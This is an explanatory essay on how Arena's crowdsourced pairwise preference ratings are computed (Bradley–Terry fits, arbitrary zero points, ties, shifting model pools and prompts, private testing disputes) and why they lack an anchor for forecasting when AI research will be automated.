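# Why crowdsourced preference ratings lack an anchor for forecasting AI research automation

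## Arena ratings and the forecasting question

Arena is a public website where people compare answers from two AI models without knowing which models wrote them, and vote for the answer they prefer. The company behind the site uses the votes to compute a rating for each model, such as 1,527, and publishes a ranking. The site opened in 2023 as a university project called Chatbot Arena, was renamed LMArena in 2025, and became Arena in January 2026. It now rates more than 400 large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and the top rating has risen as newer models have arrived.

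If Arena ratings rise at a steady pace, extending the trend might show when AI research will be automated, meaning that AI systems do the work of AI researchers without them. Whether the ratings can support such a forecast depends on what they measure, and they are calculated from individual votes.

### One battle, from prompt to vote

Arena calls one blind comparison a battle. A visitor types a prompt, which can be a history question, a broken piece of code or a request for a birthday poem. In *Chatbot Arena*, the founders' paper describing the platform, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they suggest no prompts because they wanted varied requests close to real use. The platform then picks two models and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. A visitor who cannot choose yet may keep chatting with both.

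*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes four voting buttons on the site in 2023 and 2024: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Voters are unpaid, and the site reveals the two models' names only after they vote. It draws a new pair of models for the next prompt, even within the same chat.

The founders asked voters to compare answers instead of marking them out of ten because, as Chiang and colleagues point out, a consistent grading standard is hard to set across a large crowd. Two people may agree on which of two answers is better even if one would give it a seven and the other a nine. The exception is the "both are bad" button, which the site added on 29 April 2023, a few days after it began collecting votes. A voter who presses it judges both answers against their own standard of what is acceptable.

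According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ratings use only votes from people who did not yet know which models they were judging. Visitors can also compare two models they pick by name, but those votes don't count toward the public ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes an experiment, begun in March 2026, that turned a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. Votes from these battles have counted toward the ratings since 12 May. They are always a plain A or B, because Arena discards the battle if the user skips the choice, so the ratings no longer use only four-way votes.

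### Who runs Arena, and who uses its ratings

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built Chatbot Arena within LMSYS, a research collective. It got its own web address in September 2024, when LMSYS described it as mature enough to stand alone (*Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). In 2025 the team formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc. (McKay, *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*). The company launched its first commercial product, a paid evaluation service, in September 2025 (Arena, 2026). The buyers include AI developers whose models appear in the public ranking. Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation*, 2026).

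In January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 Arena votes from some 90,000 people, on about 50 models. By June 2026, Arena had more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors, according to *$100M in eight months* by its chief executive, Angelopoulos. The votes cover text, images, video, web search and web development, each with its own ranking, or board.

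The text board is the oldest. As of 22 November 2026, it had 9,241,799 votes and listed 427 models under the heading "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a rating of 1,527 (Arena, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503, one point more than the company's newer Claude Fable 5.2. Arena also computes separate ratings for particular kinds of prompt, so a model can have several ratings at once. On the same day, Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,549 in the table restricted to prompts about software and IT (Arena, 2026).

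AI developers use the site before release as well as after. They enter unfinished models under codenames and use the public's votes to help choose what to ship. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-5 there as "summit". Journalists follow the board closely. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly round-up from a Chinese technology news outlet, gives the latest ratings and includes a note that they reflect users' subjective preference and should not be compared across boards. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) credit the site with enormous influence over the media, the industry and academic work. They had no obvious reason to flatter it, since they criticize how it treats different developers and several of them work at Cohere, a company with models on the board.

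### Why the date of automated AI research matters

People now do much of the work of improving AI models: they think of experiments, write and fix the code, and interpret the results. The number of people who can do this is limited, and training a new one takes years. If AI systems could do the whole job, a developer could run as many copies as its computers allowed, and those copies would help build a successor that was better at the same job. Progress might then speed up a great deal, or only a little, because experiments would still need computing power and large training runs would still take time. Forecasters disagree about which is more likely, but the date when AI systems can do the whole job matters either way, because methods for checking that an AI system is safe take years to develop, as do laws and the agencies that enforce them. A government that expects this to happen in twenty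 years rather than two has time to develop better tools than the ones it has now.

### What a dated forecast needs

Suppose someone wants to know when a pot of water will boil. The thermometer reads 40 °C and climbs 5 degrees a minute. Water boils at 100 °C, so there are 60 degrees to go, and the answer is 12 minutes. The calculation is

time left = (value at the milestone − value now) ÷ rise per unit of time

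and it has the same form whether the measure is a temperature or a rating. It needs three things.

1. A measure that keeps its meaning over time.
2. A trend in that measure, regular enough to extend.
3. A value of the measure that marks the milestone.

A temperature of 60 °C is equally hot whenever it is measured, but human judgments are less dependable, as Arena's own votes show. Chen and colleagues examined about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed, either because the developer had frozen a dated version or because the model's files were public and fixed. Fourteen of these pairs met often in both years. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023 had been. The most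 likely explanation is that people had grown used to better AI. Anyone using the share of "both are bad" votes to measure quality would have wrongly concluded that the models were getting worse.

The preferences were much more stable. Within the same unchanged pairs, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. This supports ratings, which depend on which model beats which. But the result covers only pairs of unchanged models, and a forecaster wants to follow a ranking in which the models keep changing.

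Forecasters can extend a curve as well as a straight line if they have reason to think that whatever produced it will continue. Even when a measure's scale stays fixed, its values can fluctuate too much, or cover too short a period, to support a forecast two years ahead.

The milestone value is easy to overlook in the water example because everybody knows it. Suppose the top rating in a ranking is 1,500 and rises by exactly 50 points a year. If automated AI research comes at 1,600, it is two years away, but if it comes at 1,800 or 2,500, it is six or twenty years away. More votes would make the estimates of the top rating and its growth rate more precise, but they wouldn't help determine which of those dates is right.

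### Anchors and origins

An anchor is a point on a scale that corresponds to some fact outside the scale. For example, 0 °C is the temperature at which ice melts at ordinary air pressure, so anyone can check that mark on a thermometer by putting it in melting ice.

The origin of a scale is only the point where counting starts. A thermometer maker might scratch evenly spaced lines on a glass tube and write 0 beside the lowest. The thermometer would show that today is six lines warmer than yesterday, but not whether the pond is about to freeze. Writing 1,000 beside the lowest line instead of 0 would change every reading but add no information. To find out which reading corresponds to freezing, the maker has to stand the tube in melting ice and note where the liquid stops.

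Chiang and colleagues set one model's Arena score to zero in their calculations, but the choice was arbitrary because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predicted votes. The gaps between ratings are meaningful because they represent the chance that voters will prefer one model to another. An anchor would require more, such as a finding that only models above a certain rating can carry out a research project unaided.

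Chen and colleagues use "re-anchor" in a weaker sense than "anchor" has here. They propose to re-anchor harsh or lenient verdicts by comparing them with verdicts from the same month on other models that have not changed. This reduces the average upward drift in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19. But the reference is still a set of AI models judged by the same public. The correction helps a measure keep its meaning, but it doesn't establish what any particular value implies about the world outside the voting.

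Even if a measure has a true anchor, the anchor may not be at the point forecasters need. Knowing where ice melts is not enough to work out where water boils, which has to be measured separately. Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, so the value at that milestone is unknown for every measure, including tests of research skill. Forecasters have to infer it from easier things that AI can already do, and some measures provide more evidence for that inference than others.

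### Why forecasters turn to ratings

Arena ratings are attractive for forecasting because they are public and arrive quickly. According to Arena's changelog, new models joined at least one leaderboard on 17 days between 1 and 26 October 2026.

They also cover nearly every model. The November 2026 text leaderboard still ranks the March 2023 version of GPT-4, at number 307, and small early models down to StableLM Tuned Alpha 7B, in last place. Few tests have such a long unbroken record. A benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models) that appeared in 2025 may never have been run on the models of 2023, so a forecaster who wants a trend has to run it on them or do without. Tunguz (2026), in *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier*, could use Arena ratings to compare models with downloadable weights to closed ones over the whole period from 2023 to 2026.

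Arena ratings also have no upper limit, so a model that regularly beats the current leader gets a higher rating. A benchmark with right and wrong answers has a maximum score of 100%, and once the leading models get close to it, scores can barely rise, however much better the next models are. Chiang and colleagues add that fixed question sets can leak into training data, which inflates scores. Visitors to Arena bring new prompts every day. Singh and colleagues criticize Arena but accept that a site of this kind can in principle keep up with the models it ranks.

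### The claim and the opposing view

The claim to be tested is that there is no rating, whether 1,600, 2,500 or any other, at which a model can replace AI researchers while models rated well below it cannot. Ratings may still measure something real, and better models may usually have higher ones. The claim is about the milestone value in the calculation above, so it would hold even if the trend were perfectly smooth.

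The opposing view is that a rating is a usable stand-in for general ability. People bring many kinds of problems to Arena, so a model that wins on most of them is probably more capable overall. Arena partly supports this view in its reply to critics, where it argues that any more than trivial gain in score has to come from substantial improvement in the model. Arena was defending its own product in a dispute about private testing, and the statement does not mention research. Still, if the statement is right, a forecaster might not need an anchor built into the rating scale and could use a benchmark of harder work as the anchor instead. The forecaster would first predict the rating that models will have on some future date, then use the past relation between ratings and benchmark scores to predict the benchmark score. This works only if that relation is close among today's models and stays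 the same for models that nobody has built yet.

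## How votes become a score, and why only differences count

Arena turns millions of votes on pairs of answers into one number per model. Counting wins would be unfair to a model that mostly met strong opponents, so the rating method has to account for who beat whom. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), a tutorial on the site's methods, gives the example of a player who wins only 15 of 50 games but earns a high rating because most of those wins came against top-20 opponents.

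### The Bradley–Terry model

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for experiments in which people compare things two at a time. Arena chose it because it has a long record with such comparisons, is quick to compute, and can include extra terms, which the company uses to correct for answer style.

The formula gives each AI model a single number, its strength, written θ (the Greek letter theta). If two models i and j have strengths θᵢ and θⱼ, then

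P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

where e is the constant 2.718. Two equally strong models each have a 50% chance. A model whose strength is 1.1 higher has a 75% chance, or odds of three to one. Odds multiply along a chain, so if A is a three-to-one favorite over B, and B over C, the formula makes A a nine-to-one favorite over C. Real votes need not follow this pattern, since people may like A better than B for its accuracy and C better than A for its wit. In that case no set of strengths matches all three pairs exactly.

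Nobody observes the strengths directly. Software looks for the ones that make the recorded votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. For each battle it takes the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual result, and it adds these up:

L = sum over all battles of [ y × ln P(i beats j) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − P(i beats j)) ]

Here y is 1 if i won and 0 if j won, so only one of the two terms counts in each battle. Suppose A won 75 of 100 battles against B. L is −69.3 for a strength difference of 0, −56.2 for a difference of 1.1, and −62.7 for a difference of 2. L is highest at about 1.1, where the predicted win rate for A matches the 75% observed. With 400 models, the software adjusts all the strengths together to maximize L.

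### Ties count as half a win

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't allow for ties, so when Arena adopted it in December 2023, it counted each tie as half a win and half a loss by setting y to 0.5. The code in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, which comes from one of Arena's notebooks, treats "both are bad" votes the same way, so a tie between two excellent answers has the same effect on the ratings as a tie between two useless ones.

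Of the 1.8 million battles from May 2023 to August 2024 that Chen and colleagues examined, 18.7% ended in a tie and 17.0% in "both are bad", so more than a third had no winner. Other statistical models give ties their own probability, and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli et al., 2024) develops one for Arena's votes.

A win is worth one point and a tie half a point, so the formula predicts a model's expected score, which is not quite its chance of winning. A model that wins 40 battles in 100, loses 30 and ties 30 has a score of 55%.

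### Why Arena stopped updating ratings battle by battle

Chiang and colleagues started in 2023 with Elo, the rating system familiar from chess. Elo predicts results with the same kind of curve as Bradley–Terry, but it changes the ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K controls how far one battle can move a rating. Arena's early code started every model at 1,000 and set K to 4, so after a first battle between two newcomers the winner had 1,002 and the loser 998.

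The problem with this version of Elo, which statisticians call "online", is that the order of the games affects the scores. Suppose two models start at 1,000 and each beats the other once. With K at 32, large enough to make the effect visible, the winner of the first battle rises to 1,016, then loses the second and ends at 998.5, while its opponent ends at 1,001.5. If the two votes had arrived in the opposite order, the other model would be ahead.

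Elo's sensitivity to order is useful in chess, because players improve and decline, so their recent games are better evidence than their old ones. Arena said its own case is different because it has the complete record of battles and most AI models do not change after release. Chiang and colleagues first tried to remove the order effect by running Elo on the battles in 1,000 shuffled orders, which steadied the ratings but made the margins of error too wide. Arena then switched to a single Bradley–Terry fit to all the votes, which does not depend on their order. The rankings hardly changed, but the margins now reflected how many votes each AI model had.

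The single fit depends on each model staying the same. Arena therefore separated two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 that it had previously rated as one. The March 2023 version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152. Arena could not tell whether people really preferred the March version, because the voters and their prompts might have changed over the summer, and the March version had not been compared with the newest models.

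*Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) describes the trade-off in general terms. Online scores adapt when conditions change but never settle, while a single fit converges on the true strengths as votes accumulate, provided that fixed true strengths exist.

### From strengths to published ratings

A strength of 1.1 is awkward to read, so the people who publish ratings stretch the numbers and add a constant C:

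rating = C + (400 ÷ ln 10) × θ, or about C + 174 × θ

The stretching factor comes from chess. It makes a gap of 400 points equal to odds of ten to one, and the expected score of the higher-rated model becomes

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 on the text board, 1,527 to 1,503, is a gap of 24 points. Dividing 24 by 400 gives 0.06, and 10 to the power 0.06 is 1.15. The odds are 1.15 to 1, so Gemini's expected score is 1.15 ÷ 2.15, or about 53%. If 36 of every 100 battles had no winner, as in 2023 and 2024, Gemini would win about 35 and lose about 29. (Because Arena's fit has separate terms for style, this describes answers of similar length and formatting.)

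A gap of 159 points gives odds of 10 to the power 0.3975, or 2.5 to 1, and an expected score of 2.5 ÷ 3.5, about 71%.

| Gap in points | Odds | Expected score of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 24 | 1.15 to 1 | 53% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 159 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

### Why votes cannot fix the origin

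Every prediction in the table depends on a gap. The votes contain no information about the constant C, and the proof takes two lines. Add the same number c to every model's strength:

(θᵢ + c) − (θⱼ + c) = θᵢ − θⱼ

The formula for P uses only this difference, so every predicted probability, and therefore L, stays exactly the same.

Strengths of 0 and 1.1 fit the votes exactly as well as strengths of 50 and 51.1, and more votes would not help choose between the two pairs. The software's developers therefore have to add a rule. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a common one, a small penalty on large strengths, which gives the calculation a single answer. A penalty on the squared strengths is smallest when their average is zero, so the average model in the fit gets a rating of C. Ameli et al. impose constraints on their own model because its parameters are not unique either.

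Arena has published more than one rule for setting the origin of its scale. Under the original Elo system, the origin came from the starting value of 1,000. An early version of its Bradley–Terry code multiplied the strengths by 400, added 1,000, and then shifted all the ratings equally so that LLaMA-13B, a small model Meta released in early 2023, scored exactly 800. (That code measures strength in powers of ten, so multiplying by 400 gives the usual scale.) The notebook version that *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* reproduced in August 2024 has no adjustment for LLaMA-13B and simply adds 1,000. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the multiplying and adding "purely cosmetic", which is accurate as far as predictions go.

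Arena later replaced this code with a package called Arena-Rank, which the company says computes all its leaderboards. The announcement describes faster calculations and a new way of weighting battles but gives no rule for setting the origin. The example in Arena-Rank's documentation uses votes that Arena released in July 2025 and gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 1,124. The same model scored 1,464 on Arena's board for expert prompts in November 2025. The votes, the prompts and the set of models all differed, so it is unclear how much of the 340-point gap comes from the origin. Someone who plotted both scores on one chart would see a large improvement in a model that had not changed.

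According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the company has logged every change to its methods since July 2025, and up to 26 October 2026 the log has no entry for a change of origin. A forecaster who uses only Arena's own ratings from this period probably doesn't have to correct for one.

Researchers who fit their own ratings set the scale in still other ways. Chen and colleagues give the June 2023 version of GPT-4 a rating of 1,000, although Arena had listed it at 1,152. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, center their scale on 1,500 and note that "only differences are meaningful" on it. No vote could be evidence against any of these choices.

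A shift in a rating scale's zero point is easy to mistake for a real change in the models' relative strength. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) describes a separate ranking, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o judges debates between AI models. Adding one new model to a fit with eleven others raised the rating of Mixtral 8×22B from 1,308 to 1,331 and that of Mixtral 8×7B from 1,325 to 1,349. The two rose almost equally, so the gap between them grew only from 17 points to 18, and the stronger model's expected score against the other rose from 52.4% to 52.6%. The paper treats movements of this kind as evidence that Bradley–Terry ratings are less stable than those from TrueSkill, a rival system, even though this one barely changed the predicted result between the two models.

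The same caution applies to comparing scores from different tables on Arena's site. As *Polyrating* (2024) explains, rating systems usually fit each kind of task separately. Gemini 4 Carbon has a score of 1,549 for prompts about software and IT and 1,527 for everyday chat, but this doesn't show that it is better at software. The two scores come from separate fits, and the votes don't determine how the two scales' zero points relate.

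An arbitrary zero point does not by itself rule out a forecast. The time left depends on the difference between today's rating and the rating at the milestone, so any constant added to every rating cancels. If someone could show that automated AI research will arrive with the first model rated 300 points above Gemini 4 Carbon, the forecast would be the same whether Arena listed Gemini's rating as 1,527 or 0. But a 300-point lead means only that the new model would be expected to score about 85% in battles against Gemini 4 Carbon. Finding out whether it could also do AI research would require testing it on research tasks.

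### Why percentage gaps are meaningless

The percentage difference between two ratings is not meaningful because it depends on where the scale puts zero. The 24-point gap between 1,527 and 1,503 is 1.6% of the lower rating. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating changes no prediction, but the two models then have 527 and 503, and the same gap is 4.8%. If the lower-rated model had a rating of 0, the value Chiang and colleagues gave one model in their calculations, the percentage would be undefined. The higher-rated model's expected score is 53% in every case.

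Temperatures have the same problem. A rise from 10 °C to 20 °C doubles the number in Celsius but increases it by 36% in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68. Percentages make sense for lengths and prices because zero on those scales means none of the quantity, but an Arena rating of zero does not mean that a model has no ability.

The error is just as misleading for growth. Chen and colleagues calculated an average rating of 823 for the models that met in battles in May 2023, and 1,067 for those in August 2024. That looks like growth of 30%. On a scale where the June version of GPT-4 has Arena's 1,152 instead of 1,000, every rating is 152 points higher and the growth is 25%. A forecaster who assumed steady percentage growth would therefore get a different date from each scale. The authors avoid the problem by giving an expected score, which is about 78% for a model picked at random from the later month's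 battles against one from the earlier month's. (The formula gives 80% for a gap of 245 points, but the models within each month varied, and large gaps add less and less to the score.)

### What one point measures

A scale needs a unit as well as an origin, and the unit on Arena's scale comes from the odds that one model beats another. A 100-point gap means that the higher-rated model has an expected score of 64% against the lower one, whether the ratings are 1,000 and 1,100 or 1,400 and 1,500. The two gaps are equal only in that sense. Similarly, a sprinter who beats a rival in 64% of their races could be a hundredth of a second faster on average, or half a second faster if the rival's form is very uneven. The odds depend on both the difference in speed and the amount of luck in each race.

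The "luck" on Arena comes from who votes, what they ask, and how the software counts their votes. Kargi and Salinas showed how much the choice of judge can matter by having eight AI models, instead of people, judge answers by 55 models from a public set of Arena battles. Each AI judge agreed with the human voter in fewer than half of the battles, counting ties. Even so, the resulting rankings were close to the human one, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match). The sizes of the gaps between models were much less accurate. Ratings differed from the human ones by 28 to 63 points on average, depending on the judge. Strong models came out too high and weak ones too low, which exaggerated the gaps between them.

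Kargi and Salinas attribute the stretching to how they recorded the verdicts. The AI judges marked each answer out of ten on several criteria, and the software counted any lead, however small, as a full win. When Kargi and Salinas instead converted each lead into a probability of winning, using the same answers and marks, the average error fell to about 18 points.

Ties affect the unit too, because each one pulls the expected score toward 50%. In the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, excluding closely matched pairs, the stronger model won about two-thirds of the battles that had a winner. Odds of two to one correspond to a gap of 120 points. But if 36% of all battles have no winner and each model gets half a point for those, the stronger model's expected score falls from 67% to 61%, and the gap shrinks to 75 points. Chen and colleagues also fitted ratings without ties and found a correlation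 of 0.999 with their main ratings. This is good evidence that ties hardly affect the order of the models, but not that the gaps stay the same size, because stretching one of the scales doesn't change the correlation.

This makes trends hard to interpret, because voters grew harsher toward unchanged models, with "both are bad" votes rising from 15.5% to 23.3%. Across Chen and colleagues' data, the increase replaced votes for a winner, while ties stayed level. If the stronger model in a pair wins two-thirds of the decided battles throughout and 19% of battles are ties, the rise in "both are bad" votes alone would shrink the score gap from 77 points to 68. The gap would be 12% smaller even though neither the models nor the choices of people who pick a winner had changed. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a 50-point gap represents the same difference between answers in one year's votes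 as in another's.

Easy prompts have a similar effect. If someone asks for the capital of France, any recent model will get it right, and the vote will be a tie or depend on something other than accuracy. Suppose half of all prompts are like this, so that two models score 50% each on them, and the stronger model scores 75% on the rest. Ratings fitted to the harder half would put it 191 points ahead, but over all prompts it scores 62.5%, a lead of 89 points. Even if it won every one of the harder battles, it would score 75% overall and lead by 191 points. As models improve, more prompts become easy for all of the leading ones, which can keep their ratings close even if the differences in their abilities on harder work grow.

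Arena's categories offer a way to estimate how strong this effect could be. In November 2025 Arena introduced a separate ranking for expert-level prompts, which it selects for specificity and depth of reasoning. It reported that these prompts produce "sharper separations between models", but they made up only 5.5% of the total. If a new model beat the current leader in every battle on expert prompts and scored 50% against it on everything else, its overall score would be 52.75%. That would give it a lead of 19 points, less than Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Claude Opus 4.6. The expert ranking would show a far larger gap, but that gap would still measure the odds that the people who write those prompts prefer one answer to another.

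## How the rated pool, the votes and the scoring rules move a score

In 2023, every strong new model on Arena pulled down the ratings of the older ones. This should no longer happen if the Bradley–Terry formula describes the votes correctly. But the formula is an approximation, and where it fails, a model's rating can move even though the model has not changed. A forecaster who extends a trend needs to know how large these movements are.

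### Newcomers under Elo and under Bradley–Terry

In the online Elo system, one model gains as many points from a battle as the other loses. Suppose an old model has a rating of 1,000 and a much better one joins at the same rating. The newcomer scores 76% in their battles where Elo predicts 50%, so with K at 4 it gains about one point per battle at first. The gap grows until it reaches 200 points, where Elo predicts 76%. The two ratings still add up to 2,000, so the newcomer ends near 1,100 and the old model drops to about 900, even though the old model's answers are as good as before.

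The same thing happens in a larger pool. If every model starts with 1,000 points and battles only transfer points between models, the average stays at 1,000 however good the models become. An unchanged model's rating falls as the others improve, and the current leaders' ratings understate how much better they are than the leaders of a year ago.

A Bradley–Terry fit doesn't transfer points between models, so it can place the newcomer 200 points above the old model without moving the old model. Suppose the pool contains a second old model, 100 points below the first. If the formula is right, the newcomer will score about 85% against this second model, as a 300-point gap predicts. The new battles are then consistent with the old ones, so the gap between the two old models changes only by chance.

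For published ratings to stay steady, both the gaps between models and the zero point must stay fixed. If the software sets the average strength to zero, adding a strong new model raises the average and lowers every other rating by the same amount. Arena has avoided this by holding one model's rating constant. According to Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, this reference model was Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, with its score fixed at 1,114.

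If the reference model is fixed and the formula is correct, adding new models does not lower old models' scores. But the formula describes each model with a single number, and real models are better at some things than at others.

### A toy example with two kinds of prompt

This example uses three imaginary models. Steady is equally good at code and writing, Coder is excellent at code but poor at writing, and Junior is weak at both. Half of the prompts are about code and half are about writing, and voters compare each pair of models equally often.

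| Expected score | Code | Writing | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady against Coder | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Steady against Junior | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Coder against Junior | 94% | 50% | 72% |

Within each kind of prompt, the results follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. On code, Coder is a four-to-one favorite over Steady, and Steady is a four-to-one favorite over Junior, so Coder is a sixteen-to-one favorite over Junior, which is a 94% chance of winning.

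Over all prompts, Steady and Coder are level when they meet each other, but their results against Junior would put Steady 76 points ahead of Coder. Steady's 80% against Junior corresponds to a lead of 241 points, and Coder's 72% to a lead of 165. This happens because Coder would beat Junior on most code prompts even if it were much less skilled at coding, so its extra skill wins it few votes, while its poor writing loses it many.

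No set of three strengths matches all these results, so the maximum-likelihood fit is a compromise that puts Steady 20 points ahead of Coder. That gap moves when something else changes, even though Steady and Coder stay the same.

| Situation | Fitted gap between Steady and Coder |
|---|---|
| Original three models | Steady ahead by 20 |
| Junior leaves and its battles no longer count | 0 |
| Code rises from 50% to 60% of prompts | Coder ahead by 22 |
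| Steady and Coder meet a tenth as often as the other pairs | Steady ahead by 60 |
| Senior, a four-to-one favorite over Steady at both tasks, replaces Junior | Coder ahead by 20 |
| Senior joins and Junior stays | 0 |

A newcomer can raise or lower an unchanged model's rating, depending on the models' strengths and on which model is the reference. In the last row, if Coder is the reference, with a fixed rating of 1,000, Steady falls from 1,020 to 1,000 when Senior arrives. If Steady is the reference instead, Coder rises from 980 to 1,000.

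Both the pool and the prompts are likely to change over several years. Singh and colleagues found that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. The score of a model that was good at Russian would have risen relative to that of a model that wasn't, even if neither model had changed.

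How much this matters depends on how badly the formula fits real votes. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) tests the fit by predicting held-out comparisons. After the paper's method removed some comparisons, Bradley–Terry predicted the held-out ones no worse than each pair's own past win rate did. According to the paper, where a misfit persists, the ranking is only a projection of the remaining comparisons and does not recover a true overall order.

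Removing a model from real data gives a more direct measure. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) took a public set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models and deleted the model with the most influence on the overall ranking, along with its 6.2% of the votes. Of the remaining models, 28 changed rank, one of them by 10 places. The correlation between the old and new rankings fell by only 0.03, which means about 1.5% of all pairs of models swapped order. Many models have nearly equal ratings, so a shift of a few points can move one past several others.

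### Private tests, sampling and retired models

The toy example assumes that chance and the public decide which models face each other. On Arena, the company and the AI developers also influence this, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* is the most detailed study of how. Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena leaves private tests out of the data it releases, so to find them they collected another 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models which company had made them. They acknowledge that this method may have attributed some models to the wrong company.

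Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. Meta had 16 more on the image leaderboard. A developer could see each variant's score and publish only the best. In the conference version of the paper, they add that one developer tested 27 variants before releasing a single model publicly, which ranked second.

Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the result, because every score is partly luck and the highest one probably benefited from more luck than most. In a simulation of variants with an average rating of 1,200, the expected top score rose with the number of variants. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text, and the two figures are hard to reconcile.

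The researchers also entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, on the real site without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Each score had a margin of error of around 20 points or more, so chance could explain all of the first difference and at least part of the second.

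Arena also showed some models more often than others. A Google or OpenAI model appeared in as many as 34% of battles on its busiest day, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. If the Bradley–Terry formula were exactly right, uneven sampling would make some ratings less precise without pushing them up or down. In the toy example, where the formula is wrong, uneven sampling widened a gap from 20 points to 60.

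A developer whose models appear more often also gets more of the public's prompts to learn from. Google received an estimated 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%. These prompts are useful because some recur. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

The researchers tested how much such data could help by training three copies of a small model on the same amount of material, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of it. They then ran the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, with an AI model as the judge. The copies scored 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Training on Arena data had made the models much better at answering Arena's prompts but no better at the exam. For a forecast of research ability, such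 a gain is more worrying than a lucky score because it would persist however many votes Arena collected.

The study also found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of the closed models and nearly 90% of the open ones.

A retired model's votes stay in the data and reflect the prompts people used before it retired. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of this with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task and 20% of the time on the second. Most early battles used the first task, and most later ones used the second. Retiring D halfway through changed the final ranking of the four models.

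Retirement also weakens the links between old and new models. If two groups of models are never compared, directly or through other models, the votes can't measure the gap between them, and each group's scores have their own arbitrary origin. Arena's pool is unlikely to split completely, because hundreds of models have overlapped in time. But a comparison between a 2023 model and a 2026 model may depend on a long chain of intermediate models, and any mismatch between the scoring formula and the votes can affect every link.

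### Arena's reply and what it changed

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects most strongly to the simulated score gain from private testing. That gain depends on how widely the variants' scores spread, and the researchers chose the spread themselves. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive.

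Both sides can be right because they are measuring different things. Suppose a developer enters 50 identical models. If each gets 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, and 36% of those votes have no winner, luck alone gives the ratings a standard deviation of about 5 points. The highest of the 50 ratings will be, on average, 2.25 standard deviations above the true value, or about 11 points, which matches Arena's figure. A 50-point gain from 20 variants would require a standard deviation of about 27 points, which is only plausible if voters really do like some variants more than others.

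New votes remove the part of the gain that came from luck, but not the part that came from real differences between variants. LMArena sees no problem with this, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the aim is a model that people enjoy using. But choosing the variant that is best at winning votes can raise the top rating without raising research ability, which matters to someone forecasting automated research.

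Private testing affects a trend less than it affects a ranking. If every year's leader gets the same bonus from it, the trend line is higher but no steeper. The line becomes too steep only if the number or variety of variants that developers test grows each year. Adding more variants also has diminishing returns. If their scores have a standard deviation of 27 points, going from 10 variants to 50 adds about 19 points to the bonus.

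LMArena replied that the identical copies' scores have overlapping margins of error, which is correct. The company also disputed a claim that open models had received only 8.8% of the data, and gave its own figure of 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues report 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models that only have downloadable weights, a total of 38.6%.

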